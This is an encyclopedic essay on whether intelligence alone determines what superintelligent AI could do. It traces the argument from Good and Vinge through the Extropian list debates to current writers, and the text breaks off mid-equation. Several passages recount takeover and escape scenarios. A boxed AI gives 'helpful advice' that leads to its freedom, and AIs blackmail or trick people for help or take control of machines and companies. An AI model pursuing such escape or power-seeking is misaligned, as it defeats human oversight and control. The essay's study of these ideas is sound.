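# Does Intelligence Alone Determine What Advanced AI Can Do? The Debate over Superintelligence

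## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, roughly as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in the late 1990s. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good argued that machines able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation builds a smarter successor. Writers have since disagreed about when such machines might arrive and how much they could achieve by being smart. Some expect a mind far above ours to cure diseases, remake industries or defeat any human opponent because of its superior thinking. Others answer that results also depend on knowledge, experiments, tools, money, cooperation and time, and that being smarter does not by itself provide more of these.

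The dispute now concerns systems close at hand. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported the next day that his machine checks of all 175,187 files had finished without errors. AI has also advanced in software. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions that AI converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another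 in under two weeks. It also mentions an AI search that found, and drafted repairs for, nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system of a kind that lets an ordinary user take over a machine.

### Intelligence, capability and power

Intelligence is the ability to solve mental problems, learn and plan. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the word in nearly this sense in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), to mean a general ability to solve problems across many domains that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. Intelligence also includes social understanding, though people often leave it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), complained in MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence* that people say success takes more than intelligence "as if charisma resided in the kidneys, rather than the brain".

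Capability is what a system can do at a given task with the tools, data and time it has. Power is the ability to change the world as one wishes, including against resistance. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, define it more briefly as the ability to modify one's environment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that power is what matters in estimating AI's effects, and that talk of "intelligence" has obscured this.

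An example helps distinguish the terms. A single mind that outthinks Nobel laureates in most fields is sealed in a room with everything it has already learned. People pass questions in through a slot and collect its answers. The mind is well suited to proving an open theorem, since a proof requires no new facts about the world and a computer outside can check it. It may be unable to say which theory of particle physics is correct because, as Amodei observes, physicists already have plenty of ingenious theories and too little accelerator data to choose among them. If someone asks for a cancer drug, the mind can list promising compounds and explain its choices, but neither it nor anyone else will yet know whether the first one works. Its power depends on what people outside the room do with its answers.

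If the same mind is moved to a laboratory with instruments, robots and technicians who follow its instructions, it is no more intelligent than before, but its capability in biology rises a great deal because it can test its guesses and learn from the ones that fail. Amodei, who worked in biology before he worked on AI, writes that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals months, and those on people often years. Many must also run in sequence, since each builds on the last. A clever experimenter will need fewer attempts, but the cells will not grow any faster. The mind has also gained only a little power, since it cannot treat patients until a hospital, a regulator and a manufacturer agree.

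Finally, the AI could run a company with a large budget and thousands of staff. It could then pay for ten laboratories, run trials side by side, hire people for the tasks it does badly, lobby for a change in the law and outbid a competitor that wants to stop it. This is power in the full sense, and most of it comes from outside the AI's mind, from investors, courts that enforce the company's contracts, and employees who follow instructions. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) makes the same point about politics in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*. He argues that a president owes his power to a government that hundreds of millions of people consider legitimate, and that the quality of his brain in isolation explains little of it.

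Descriptions of future AI often bundle all of this together. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which includes better-than-Nobel-laureate thinking, millions of copies working at 10 to 100 times human speed, internet access, the ability to give directions to people, and control of laboratory equipment through a computer. He labels only the thinking "pure intelligence". The other items describe tools, numbers and access. His forecasts about medicine are about the whole bundle, so they do not estimate what thinking alone would achieve.

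### The strong thesis and the weak thesis

The strong thesis holds that a mind with enough intelligence can obtain whatever else it needs. In the example, it could get itself from the sealed room to the head of the company by enlisting the people at the slot. The thesis's defenders accept that experiments and money matter, but claim that a very smart system needs very little to start with. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), acknowledges that good predictions about the physical world often require designing and carrying out experiments. Another supplement, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, says an AI can get outside help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or simply asking. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such an AI to crime bosses who ran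 their empires from prison, and think it plausible that a superintelligence would need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory.

The weak thesis treats intelligence as one of several inputs, so more of it achieves little while another input is scarce. Amodei describes this using a term from economics, the marginal return to intelligence, which is the extra result from a little more intelligence. His example is an air force, which needs both pilots and planes. If it has ten planes and each takes one pilot, an eleventh pilot doesn't put another plane in the air. A defender of the strong thesis would answer that sufficiently clever pilots find a way to get more planes. Much of the debate is about how far, and how fast, intelligence can overcome each such shortage.

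Speed matters because a limit that holds for a month may be overcome within ten years. Amodei expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but expects it to find ways around many of them later, though not around physical laws. For instance, it might invent laboratory methods that replace slow animal experiments. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thought that even this conceded too much to the bottlenecks, and asked how anyone could be confident that there are no ways to speed them up or get around them. That is a fair challenge to the claim that a bottleneck is permanent, but a weaker one to the claim that getting around it will take years, because a way around it could exist and still be slow.

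A definition of intelligence can settle the debate too easily in either direction. Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, until someone pointed out that this makes rulers the most intelligent people alive. By that standard, he concluded, Stalin was the most intelligent person in history. The strong thesis then becomes true by definition and uninformative. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts and mental rotation of shapes, the weak thesis is too easy to establish, because, as Patel remarks, physicists don't run the world. One reader replied that an AI with the right training could combine a great physicist's understanding with a politician's feel for people, and could work as thousands of cooperating copies. The combination of skills is a good objection to the narrow definition, but the thousands of copies depend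 on computing power, which is a resource.

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, which they divide into prediction and steering. Steering means bringing about a chosen outcome, and they give the chess program Stockfish as an example of it in a narrow domain. Both players in chess begin with the same pieces, so the result measures skill. Outside chess, people and organisations begin with very unequal resources, so an observer cannot tell from the outcome alone whether those who steered events successfully were smarter or had more resources.

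Few writers hold either thesis in its pure form. Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to the strong one. Amodei rejects both the view that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little. He expects a "messy admixture" that varies by field, and his timetable reflects this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he thinks AI more capable than everyone may be only one or two years away, but expects it to take one to five years to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Genewein and colleagues think machine intelligence is unlikely to level off near ours, but they describe a superintelligence as neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, limited by the speed of physical events, the resources needed to move matter and its own ignorance. They add that we cannot infer from these limits whether it could, say, cure ageing. In Marginal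 Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agreed with much of Amodei's essay but thought human failings, institutions and laws would constrain progress more than Amodei does, so he expected it to be slower.

Narayanan and Kapoor are closest to the weak thesis. They accept that AI capabilities may grow indefinitely, but expect the effects to spread over decades, as those of electricity did, and doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who have AI's help. Patel expects automated firms to beat their competitors by ordinary commercial means, and thinks this is a better model than a single AI that outthinks everyone. An older disagreement is about how a very smart system would come about. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities,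 in an exchange later collected as a book, and they debated the subject again in person in 2011. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, rejects the usual picture of superintelligence. In a talk that the Harvard Gazette reported in *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), he said that superintelligence is collective and has existed for thousands of years.

### Why the answer matters for catastrophic risk

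Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared catastrophe in two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. Someone who accepts the strong thesis has little hope of preventing the first step. On that view, a very smart system is dangerous even on an isolated server, as long as somebody reads what it writes. Safety then has to come from alignment, which means giving the system goals its makers find acceptable, or from not building it.

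If the weak thesis is right, there is more to do at the first link, and there are different things to watch. These include which systems hold passwords, spend money, operate laboratory equipment or give instructions to staff, and who can withdraw these permissions. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the familiar engineering measures of giving each program only the access its task requires, monitoring what it does, and installing automatic cut-offs that stop it when it crosses a set limit. In a later guide on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they say that both the benefits and the risks arise when people deploy AI, many causal steps after a gain in capability.

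The weak thesis still leaves reason to worry, because people may give AI the access it needs. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI companies might put their systems in charge of fleets of robots without being tricked into it, which is just as worrying for someone who thinks resources decide the outcome. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, argues that even AIs of human ability could defeat humanity if they came to rival it in population and resources. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), asks the reader to imagine being national security adviser to a major state when a country of some 50 million geniuses appears around 2027, thinking ten times as fast as we do. He answers the objection that such minds would have no bodies by saying that they could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, or build robots. His scenario is alarming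 on either thesis, because the geniuses have a large population and a speed advantage as well as superior minds.

### The transhumanists and the Extropians

Much of this argument first took shape among transhumanists, who want to use science and technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and the bounds of our own intelligence. The Extropians were an early and vocal branch of the movement. Their founder, More, writes in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that he and Tom W. Bell, who coined the word "extropy", launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They followed it with a statement of principles in 1990, and their Extropy Institute, which has since closed, opened an email list in 1991. Conferences began in 1994. Many transhumanists of those years, perhaps most, were broadly libertarian, and the prospect of greater-than-human intelligence was one of their lasting concerns.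 More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles*, defined extropy as "the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality, and capacity for improvement". The Extropians meant the term as a metaphor, and the Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy* expressly denies that extropy is a real force.

Intelligence comes first in that definition, and the same document contains the line "the unknown will yield to the ingenious mind". But More also warned there that an economy is too complicated for any panel of experts to grasp or direct, and he preferred many simultaneous experiments to central planning. An Extropian could therefore find support for either thesis in the movement's creed. Transhumanists did divide along these lines. According to More, some expected a singularity, a drastic acceleration of progress that superintelligence might cause in a single jump, while others expected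 technology to advance unevenly across sectors, at a pace that depends on economic and social conditions as well as on the technology.

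## How the first transhumanist writers described superintelligence

I. J. Good had written by 1959 that superior intelligence would bring everything else with it. The transhumanists of the 1990s built on his reasoning and added claims about how fast such a mind would run, how its thinking would differ from ours and how little anyone could know about the result.

### Good's last invention

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Irving John Good (1959) reasoned that because designing machines is itself mental work, people could put a good enough machine to work designing a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought this might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

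Good (1962) sketched the steps in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. Engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they can build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a little more, that of a baby Newton. They educate it, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. Good expected science to advance faster than ever before, with "giant strides every month" in medicine, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. One of the volume's editors was less sure, and warned in a note to the chapter that some problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. The editor added that human scientists might draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. The editor's example, psychical research, is a poor one, but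 the objection is an early form of the weak thesis.

Later writers mostly quote Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that since designing machines is one of these activities, an intelligence explosion would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, and he wrote that human survival depended on building it early.

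His definition guarantees the first step of the argument, because a machine that beats people at every intellectual activity also beats them at designing machines. But an explosion may not follow, because each generation could improve by less than the last. If one generation improves on its predecessor by 10 percent, the next by 5, the next by 2.5 and so on, the total gain levels off near 20 percent. Whether gains shrink or grow depends on engineering, not on how intelligence is defined.

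### Vinge's fast minds and better minds

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the intelligence explosion its popular name, the singularity. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly after. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

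Vinge compared ways of solving problems to explain why machines would speed up progress. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tries out each variation in the real world. People can run "what if's" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. The comparison is convincing for problems whose rules the thinker already knows. For other problems, a simulation can mislead because it relies on the knowledge put into it, whereas natural selection relies on real-world tests.

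Vinge introduced his two kinds of superhuman mind while arguing that nobody could keep one locked up. He asked the reader to imagine being shut in a house with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. Vinge called a mind of this kind, human-like but fast, weakly superhuman. It would have plenty of time to plan, and the masters could hardly supervise its thoughts, because a year for the prisoner is about half a minute for them. But it would get very little new information to plan with, because if the masters took ten seconds to answer a question, the prisoner would wait nearly four months.

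Strong superhumanity means thinking better as well as faster. Vinge illustrated the difference by imagining a dog's mind running very fast, and asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" would give it any human insight. Rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up, he thought, might give a different result. He admitted that a strongly superhuman mind was hard to describe, but expected it to communicate far faster than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of itself, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. He complained that many writers on superintelligence seemed to consider only the weak kind, which thinks faster but not better.

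The example of a sped-up dog shows that speed can't make up for every mental deficiency, but not that some level of understanding lies as far above people's as ours lies above a dog's. In *The Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom (2003) repeated the example but doubted that there was a sharp line between a faster mind and one with greater understanding. A person who lived long enough, made no errors and had enough scrap paper could in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. Some of those computations would take an absurdly long lifetime, so a difference in speed could still amount in practice to a difference in what a mind can understand.

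Vinge described several routes to the singularity other than artificial intelligence. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might merge with their computers through better interfaces, or biologists might improve the human brain. He thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, and claimed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

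Vinge also described a future without the singularity, in which nobody manages to automate design work and computer hardware stops improving. He thought people would probably see it as a golden age, but progress would end. In both of his futures, how far technology goes depends on intelligence. He still took the future without a singularity seriously in September 1998, when the Extropians debated his essay for two weeks. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), which contains fifteen of their messages, he ranked a very sudden singularity as the most likely outcome. He ranked no singularity at all second, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their software.

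### Intelligence in the Extropian creed

Max More made a more modest claim. In the January 1996 version of the *Extropian Principles*, he defined extropy as a measure of eight things: intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth. The 1998 definition lists only five. Intelligence comes first in both lists, which doesn't make it the cause of the other items, but More came close to calling it that in his account of history. He wrote that evolution produced ever more powerful brains, and that progress accelerated sharply once people applied "intelligence, technology, and the scientific method" to their condition. He described technology as an expression of human intellect and will.

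More's views on economics, however, suggest a limit on what intelligence alone can do. He wrote that market prices carry more information than any person or organisation could gather. If that is right, even a brilliant planner would lack much of the information it needed to run an economy, and would have to trade with others to benefit from what they know. More was also careful about the singularity. In 1996 he wrote that accelerating progress was leading to one "in the eyes of some of us". In the corresponding passage of the 1998 version, he still described progress as accelerating but no longer mentioned a singularity.

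### Yudkowsky's doubling argument

In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) announced his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to the list on 18 November. He described the essay as an attempt to drive home "the utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" and urged readers to reach the singularity as fast as possible.

The essay's best-known argument concerns Moore's law, the observation that computer performance doubles about every two years. Yudkowsky supposed that computers one day match human beings and take over the work of making computers faster. They need two years for the first doubling. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years of work, by their own sense of time, take them one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months. The waiting times form a series:

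2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. After ten doublings the machines run 1,024 times faster than at the start, and all the remaining doublings take about a day and a half. Mathematicians call a point where a quantity goes to infinity a singularity. Yudkowsky called the projection pessimistic because it assumed the machines would get faster but not smarter.

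Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, had already used a short form of the argument against Robin Hanson, who had suggested that improvements in intelligence might get harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer to make each one. Yudkowsky replied that recursive Moore's law would outpace any growth in a task's difficulty. Algebra shows that this is wrong. Suppose each doubling takes *g* times as much thought as the one before. The machines think twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes *g*/2 times as long as the last. Yudkowsky's four years assume that *g* is 1, but Hanson's question was how large *g* is. If *g* is 1.5, computing power still goes to infinity, but after eight years. If *g* is 2, every doubling takes two years, as under the ordinary Moore's law. If *g* is larger than 2, progress slows down.

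Some of the work may also take a fixed amount of calendar time. If each doubling of computing power requires a new chip factory that takes three months to build, computing power can grow at most sixteen-fold a year, which is very fast but still finite.

Members of the list objected at once. Hanson (1996) replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed an argument for a doubling every two *subjective* years. The next day another member, Eugene Leitl (1996), denied that computer power was doubling every two years, because memory bandwidth was hardly rising.

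Hanson returned to the argument on 18 September 1998, in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*. He called it the closest thing to a coherent case for explosive economic growth that he had seen, and looked for evidence of the link it assumes between the amount of thinking and the speed of improvement. If all of humanity's thinking counts, hardware should have improved faster as the population grew, but the population had tripled since 1930 and doubling times had not shortened to match. If only the thinking of hardware researchers counts, doubling their number should halve the doubling time, and Hanson doubted that anyone expected this. He also doubted that assigning large numbers of people to computer research in 1700 would have helped much. He asked whether anyone had figures on the number of researchers, so on this point he was questioning the argument more than disproving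 it.

Damien Sullivan, another member, disputed the claim that "constant, unenhanced minds" had produced Moore's law. Engineers were already using each generation of chips to design the next, and he doubted they could have built current chips without the earlier ones. The feedback Yudkowsky expected in the future was therefore already happening, and it had produced steady exponential growth, so Sullivan saw no reason why the next step should be explosive.

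Yudkowsky replied that afternoon that he had meant the passage to illustrate feedback, not to make a technical argument. He wrote that it was implausible as a real scenario, because nothing justified an endless series of doublings or the assumption that AIs would have exactly human abilities. This is a fair description of an introductory essay, but it is hard to reconcile with the 1996 exchange, in which he had offered the same calculation as a rebuttal. He still held the conclusion after giving up the calculation. With computing power equal to a human brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could create a transhuman intelligence within five years, and a singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. His stated reason for believing this was "I, personally, think I can do it", which Hanson had no way to check.

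In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) imagined a "seed AI", a program able to rewrite itself, and related its intelligence to the computing power available to it and its efficiency, meaning how much intelligence it gets from that computing power. A smarter program writes better code, which makes it more efficient and so smarter again. If each gain leads to another at least as large, the process continues. If the gains shrink quickly, the program stalls at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. This version allows for failure, which makes it a better argument than the four-year series. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI might stall at about the human level, but guessed that this would last at most ten years. His main guess was that it would stall before reaching that level, then find out how to redesign its own architecture and rapidly surpass humans.

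A little over two hours after answering Hanson, Yudkowsky posted a history of the debate in the style of the King James Bible. In it, a "cognitive engineer" named Yudkowsky declares that "intelligence is the source of all potency and power". Each participant's view of the future reflects his profession. Vinge, a mathematician, finds the future self-referential and therefore unknowable, while Hanson, an economist, finds it rapid but predictable, like every earlier revolution. Science-fiction writers, who have watched governments underfund the space programme, expect a lack of infrastructure to defeat the superintelligent. Yudkowsky criticises himself too, writing that he exalted the singularity above all things "because he loved intelligence".

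The line about potency and power is a parody, so it is a poor guide to his considered opinion when quoted alone. But his serious writing from the same year goes nearly as far. In his contribution to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, a 1998 collection of short responses, he wrote that "our world is too deeply grounded in stupidity to survive superintelligence". He expected minds beyond the singularity to be better than us at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it, so in his view intelligence would provide the right goals as well as the means of reaching them.

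### Bostrom's two technologies

Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence became the standard one. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described a mind "much smarter than the best human brains" in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He left open how anyone might build it. In an earlier version, Bostrom (1997) had listed a digital computer, a network of computers and cultured brain tissue as possibilities. The definition compares abilities and mentions no resources, so a superintelligence sealed in a room would still be a superintelligence. But because the definition includes social skills, such a mind would also be better than any human at persuading someone to open the door.

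In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*, Bostrom singled out superintelligence and nanotechnology as the two most important potential technologies. He used "nanotechnology" to mean mature molecular manufacturing, in which machines called assemblers could build almost anything atom by atom. He believed that either technology would fairly soon lead to the other, because a superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly, and nanotechnology would make it easy to build computers more powerful than a brain.

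Bostrom gave superintelligence more weight than nanotechnology. With nanotechnology alone, he expected very fast progress but no singularity, because designing complex machines and medical instruments would remain a huge task. With superintelligence alone, he thought a singularity might still occur, though the Earth would not turn into a giant computer within days. He thus saw the shortage of design, which is mental work, as the harder one to overcome.

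Pairing superintelligence with nanotechnology helps explain why so many transhumanists of the period worried little about laboratories and factories. Bostrom wrote in the FAQ that mature nanotechnology would turn manufacturing into a software problem. A mind with an assembler would need only a design and some common atoms, so thinking would be the main limit on what it could make. But it would first have to get an assembler. The FAQ reported that enthusiasts commonly guessed the first one would arrive around 2018, give or take ten years, and no general-purpose assembler exists in 2026. Without one, a superintelligence would have to use existing factories, or invent an assembler by experimenting with existing equipment.

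### Common ground and disagreements

Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom all treated a shortage of intelligence as the main thing holding civilisation back. Bostrom (2009) later made this explicit in *Superintelligence* by calling human brain power "arguably" the chief rate-limiting factor in civilisation's development. He argues that people owe their position on Earth to their brains, not to their muscles or teeth. That supports the view that human intelligence was necessary, but not that more of it would be enough. In *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Hanson pointed out that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while the speed of the human brain stayed the same. More brains were at work by the end, which gives Bostrom's claim some support, but people also had writing, tools and trade.

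The first transhumanist writers disagreed about whether speed or quality would matter more. The doubling argument relies on speed alone, which Yudkowsky considered its weakness. Vinge thought a mind that was merely fast would miss the essence of the singularity. Good estimated that electronic components were perhaps a million times faster than the brain. According to organism.earth's collection of quotes from his 1965 paper, he still thought the machine would need to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at once.

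These writers also differed on how many minds would be involved. Yudkowsky pictured a single program rewriting itself. In 1998, Vinge thought the most likely route was a network of many small processes. Good thought that if several machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or many would be a matter of definition, and he wanted a single machine under the control of the United Nations. The number of minds affects what an argument for superintelligence proves, because a million cooperating minds have an advantage in numbers even if none of them is especially clever.

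The sharpest disagreement was over whether anyone could know what a superintelligence would do. Yudkowsky set out in his essay to show that discussing life after the singularity was futile, and Vinge wrote of "an opaque wall across the future", although he also gave odds on what lay behind it. Hal Finney, another member of the list, responded in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* to the popular claim that people would understand a superintelligence no better than insects understand people. He argued that a butterfly understands nothing of human society but correctly treats a person as a large animal to avoid, and that people might predict a superintelligence about as well. Bostrom went further in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity*. He expected a superintelligence to keep the values its creators gave it, even if its sole purpose was to turn the universe into park benches,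 so anyone who knew those values could predict a good deal about the future. He added that if the future were unknowable, nobody would have any reason to try to steer it.

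## Objections from within the movement, 1996 to 1998

Some of the most careful early criticism of these ideas came from the Extropians themselves. In *What is Intelligence?*, posted to their email list on 27 September, Hanson (1996) defined intelligence as the ability to solve mental problems and asked other members where they thought it resides. He was answering Eugene Leitl, who had argued that individual human minds had hardly changed and that people had only learned to cooperate better. Leitl thought machines would improve the minds themselves, in cycles of weeks or months.

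Hanson asked what would be improving. Some would say that speeding up a brain or giving it better concepts makes it faster or more knowledgeable, but not more intelligent. He wrote that anyone who reasons this way must believe in "some special central quality" that stays fixed today and will explode once minds can alter their own hardware. Hanson suspected that little might remain after subtracting speed and knowledge. In that case, altering hardware would bring one big jump in speed, followed by smaller and smaller gains as the easy speed-ups ran out.

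Another member, David Musick, objected that better thinking skills do make a person more intelligent. Hanson (1996) agreed in a second post under the same title, two days after the first, and explained that he had been paraphrasing a view he rejected. He thought the intelligence of the world economy came mainly from the number of people, the speed of their brains and what they knew, with tools counting as stored knowledge. He too expected machine minds to speed up growth, but for a different reason. He thought the main limit on growth was how slow and expensive it is to fill a new brain with knowledge. If people could scan a brain and run it on a computer as an "upload", they could copy a trained expert like a file, which would make trained minds cheap even if none of them was brilliant.

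Dan Clemmensen, Hanson's most persistent opponent that autumn, did not think the case for rapid feedback depended on a central quality. He argued that speed and knowledge are parts of intelligence, that computers can increase both, and that a more intelligent researcher will understand intelligence better and so find further ways to increase it. This answers Hanson's question, because such a loop could run on speed and knowledge alone. Hanson replied that they had both accepted the feedback long ago, that every growing economy has it, and that they disagreed only about how fast it would run. He had already asked why a technology that augments intelligence should affect growth more than one that augments transport or communication.

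Hanson took his evidence from the computer industry. He argued that if the pace of improvement depended heavily on researchers' IQ, companies would pay a higher premium for the cleverest ones. He thought good ideas were plentiful and that the big expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out. In October he added a point he later used against Yudkowsky's doubling argument: computers had improved at a roughly constant rate for four decades while the industry hired many more researchers and gave them many more computers. Either the extra brainpower made little difference, or it helped but the design problem got harder at about the same rate.

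These explanations lead to different conclusions. If the design problem kept getting harder, companies needed ever more intelligence to maintain the same pace, so intelligence mattered a good deal. The evidence also covers only differences between people, since no company could hire a researcher far cleverer than any human. Hanson was aware of this and asked Clemmensen at what IQ he expected the effect to begin.

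Clemmensen described a scenario he called the "SI Dream", which Hanson quoted in a reply of 11 October. A graduate student programming at two in the morning connects a decision-support program to a knowledge base and uses the program to improve itself, then the computers in the dormitory, then those on the campus and the web. By the end of the trading day, the student has a controlling interest in a collection of companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Hanson called this very unrealistic, because half a century of feedback in computing had produced nothing like it. An obvious reply to Hanson is that no program of 1996 could improve software in general. Another weakness of the scenario is that most of the student's power comes from taking over other people's computers and buying their companies.

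### The 1998 discussion of Vinge's essay

Two years later Hanson tried to organise a more disciplined argument. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that people rarely examined any one topic critically. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join in on the Extropians list. I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson were among the invitees who did not comment.

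The participants never agreed on what they were examining. In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to two points. Superhuman intelligence might be possible after a few more years of technical progress, and it would bring forms of progress that people understood less well than earlier advances. Neither point covers how fast the world would change or how much power the new minds would have. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) complained that Vinge had offered no analysis for his most radical claim, about timing. Most thoughtful people would grant that our descendants might do almost unimaginable things in a billion years, but Vinge thought this likely to happen within a few years. Even Yudkowsky, who agreed with Vinge, considered the idea too abstract to test without a model of a specific AI. By 16 September Hanson had given up trying to keep the discussion to one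 well-defined claim.

The individual comments are more useful than this outcome suggests. In several of them, the commenter identifies a particular step between a smarter mind and a changed world and asks why anyone should expect it to happen.

### Doubts about intelligence itself

Hal Finney asked what "better" means when a machine designs a better machine. He pointed out that the designer needs some test of whether a new design is an improvement, and that skill at designing the next machine cannot be the only test, because the improvement would then be meaningless. IQ tests might serve at first, but a narrow engineering genius that does badly on them might be a quicker route to better machines. Sooner or later the machines would be too clever for any existing test and would have to write tests for minds more able than their own.

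Yudkowsky answered that an AI could improve itself one part at a time, so it would not need a test of general intelligence. It could check whether a part ran faster or searched deeper, or whether its new chess module could beat Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. This is a good answer for tasks that a computer can score, such as chess or proofs written in Lean. It is weaker for a skill like choosing which scientific question to study, where results may take years.

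In the same reply, Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence is "defined by its capability to remake the world". This defines superintelligence as power, which makes the strong thesis true by definition, in the same way that Stalin counts as a genius under Patel's definition.

Finney also suggested that intelligence might be just a search through possible solutions, in which case extra computing power would soon stop helping much. Suppose each step of a problem offers ten choices. Looking *n* steps ahead then means examining 10ⁿ sequences, so ten times the computing power allows one extra step, and a million times the power allows six. Yudkowsky replied that quantum computers should, in theory, handle such searches. They help less than he hoped, because if a search has no pattern to exploit, even the best quantum method needs about the square root of the usual number of operations. Ten times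 the power then allows looking two steps further ahead instead of one. A better reply is that skilled thinkers avoid most of the search. Kasparov considered far fewer positions than Deep Blue and still played at nearly the same level. There may be a limit to intelligence, but nobody knows how far above the human level it is.

Alexander Chislenko, who was designing a model economy of cooperating software agents, raised a related doubt in his comment. If people can already model the mind of a small insect, he wrote, then a million times the memory and speed will give them only "a lot of very fast insects". Anything more, he argued, would take better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or machines would have to evolve. Evolving them would take a long time if each trial involved a spacecraft, and would be dangerous if it involved a nuclear power plant.

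Vinge replied directly that a plausible link between computing power and superhuman intelligence was reason enough to watch hardware, but he did not describe the link. He took the problem more seriously in his reply to Max More, where he imagined people in 2050 explaining why superhuman machines had never arrived. They might cite "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness. Twenty doublings make hardware about a million times more powerful, but by this rule they would improve software by only twenty equal steps. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, but he suggested a way to tell. He would bet on the rule if programmers kept relying on ordinary software engineering, but he thought the singularity was probably coming if they turned to less predictable methods borrowed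 from biology.

AI developers have since done roughly what Vinge was watching for. They train large neural networks on data instead of programming each step of the behaviour they want, and have made them far more capable, partly by using more computing power. This counts against Chislenko's expectation, although better designs and more data have also contributed.

In his own comment, Hanson gave examples to support his view that improvements get harder once the easy ones are used up. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and further schooling eventually adds less to what a student can produce. Factory workers also improve more slowly the longer they do a job. Average IQ scores had risen greatly over the previous century, but at a steady pace. These examples show that learning need not accelerate. However, the learner's brain stays much the same in all of them, and Yudkowsky objected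 to comparisons of this kind. Evolution designed human minds, whereas a self-improving AI would design itself. Its progress would therefore follow an equation of a different form:

dy/dt = P(y)

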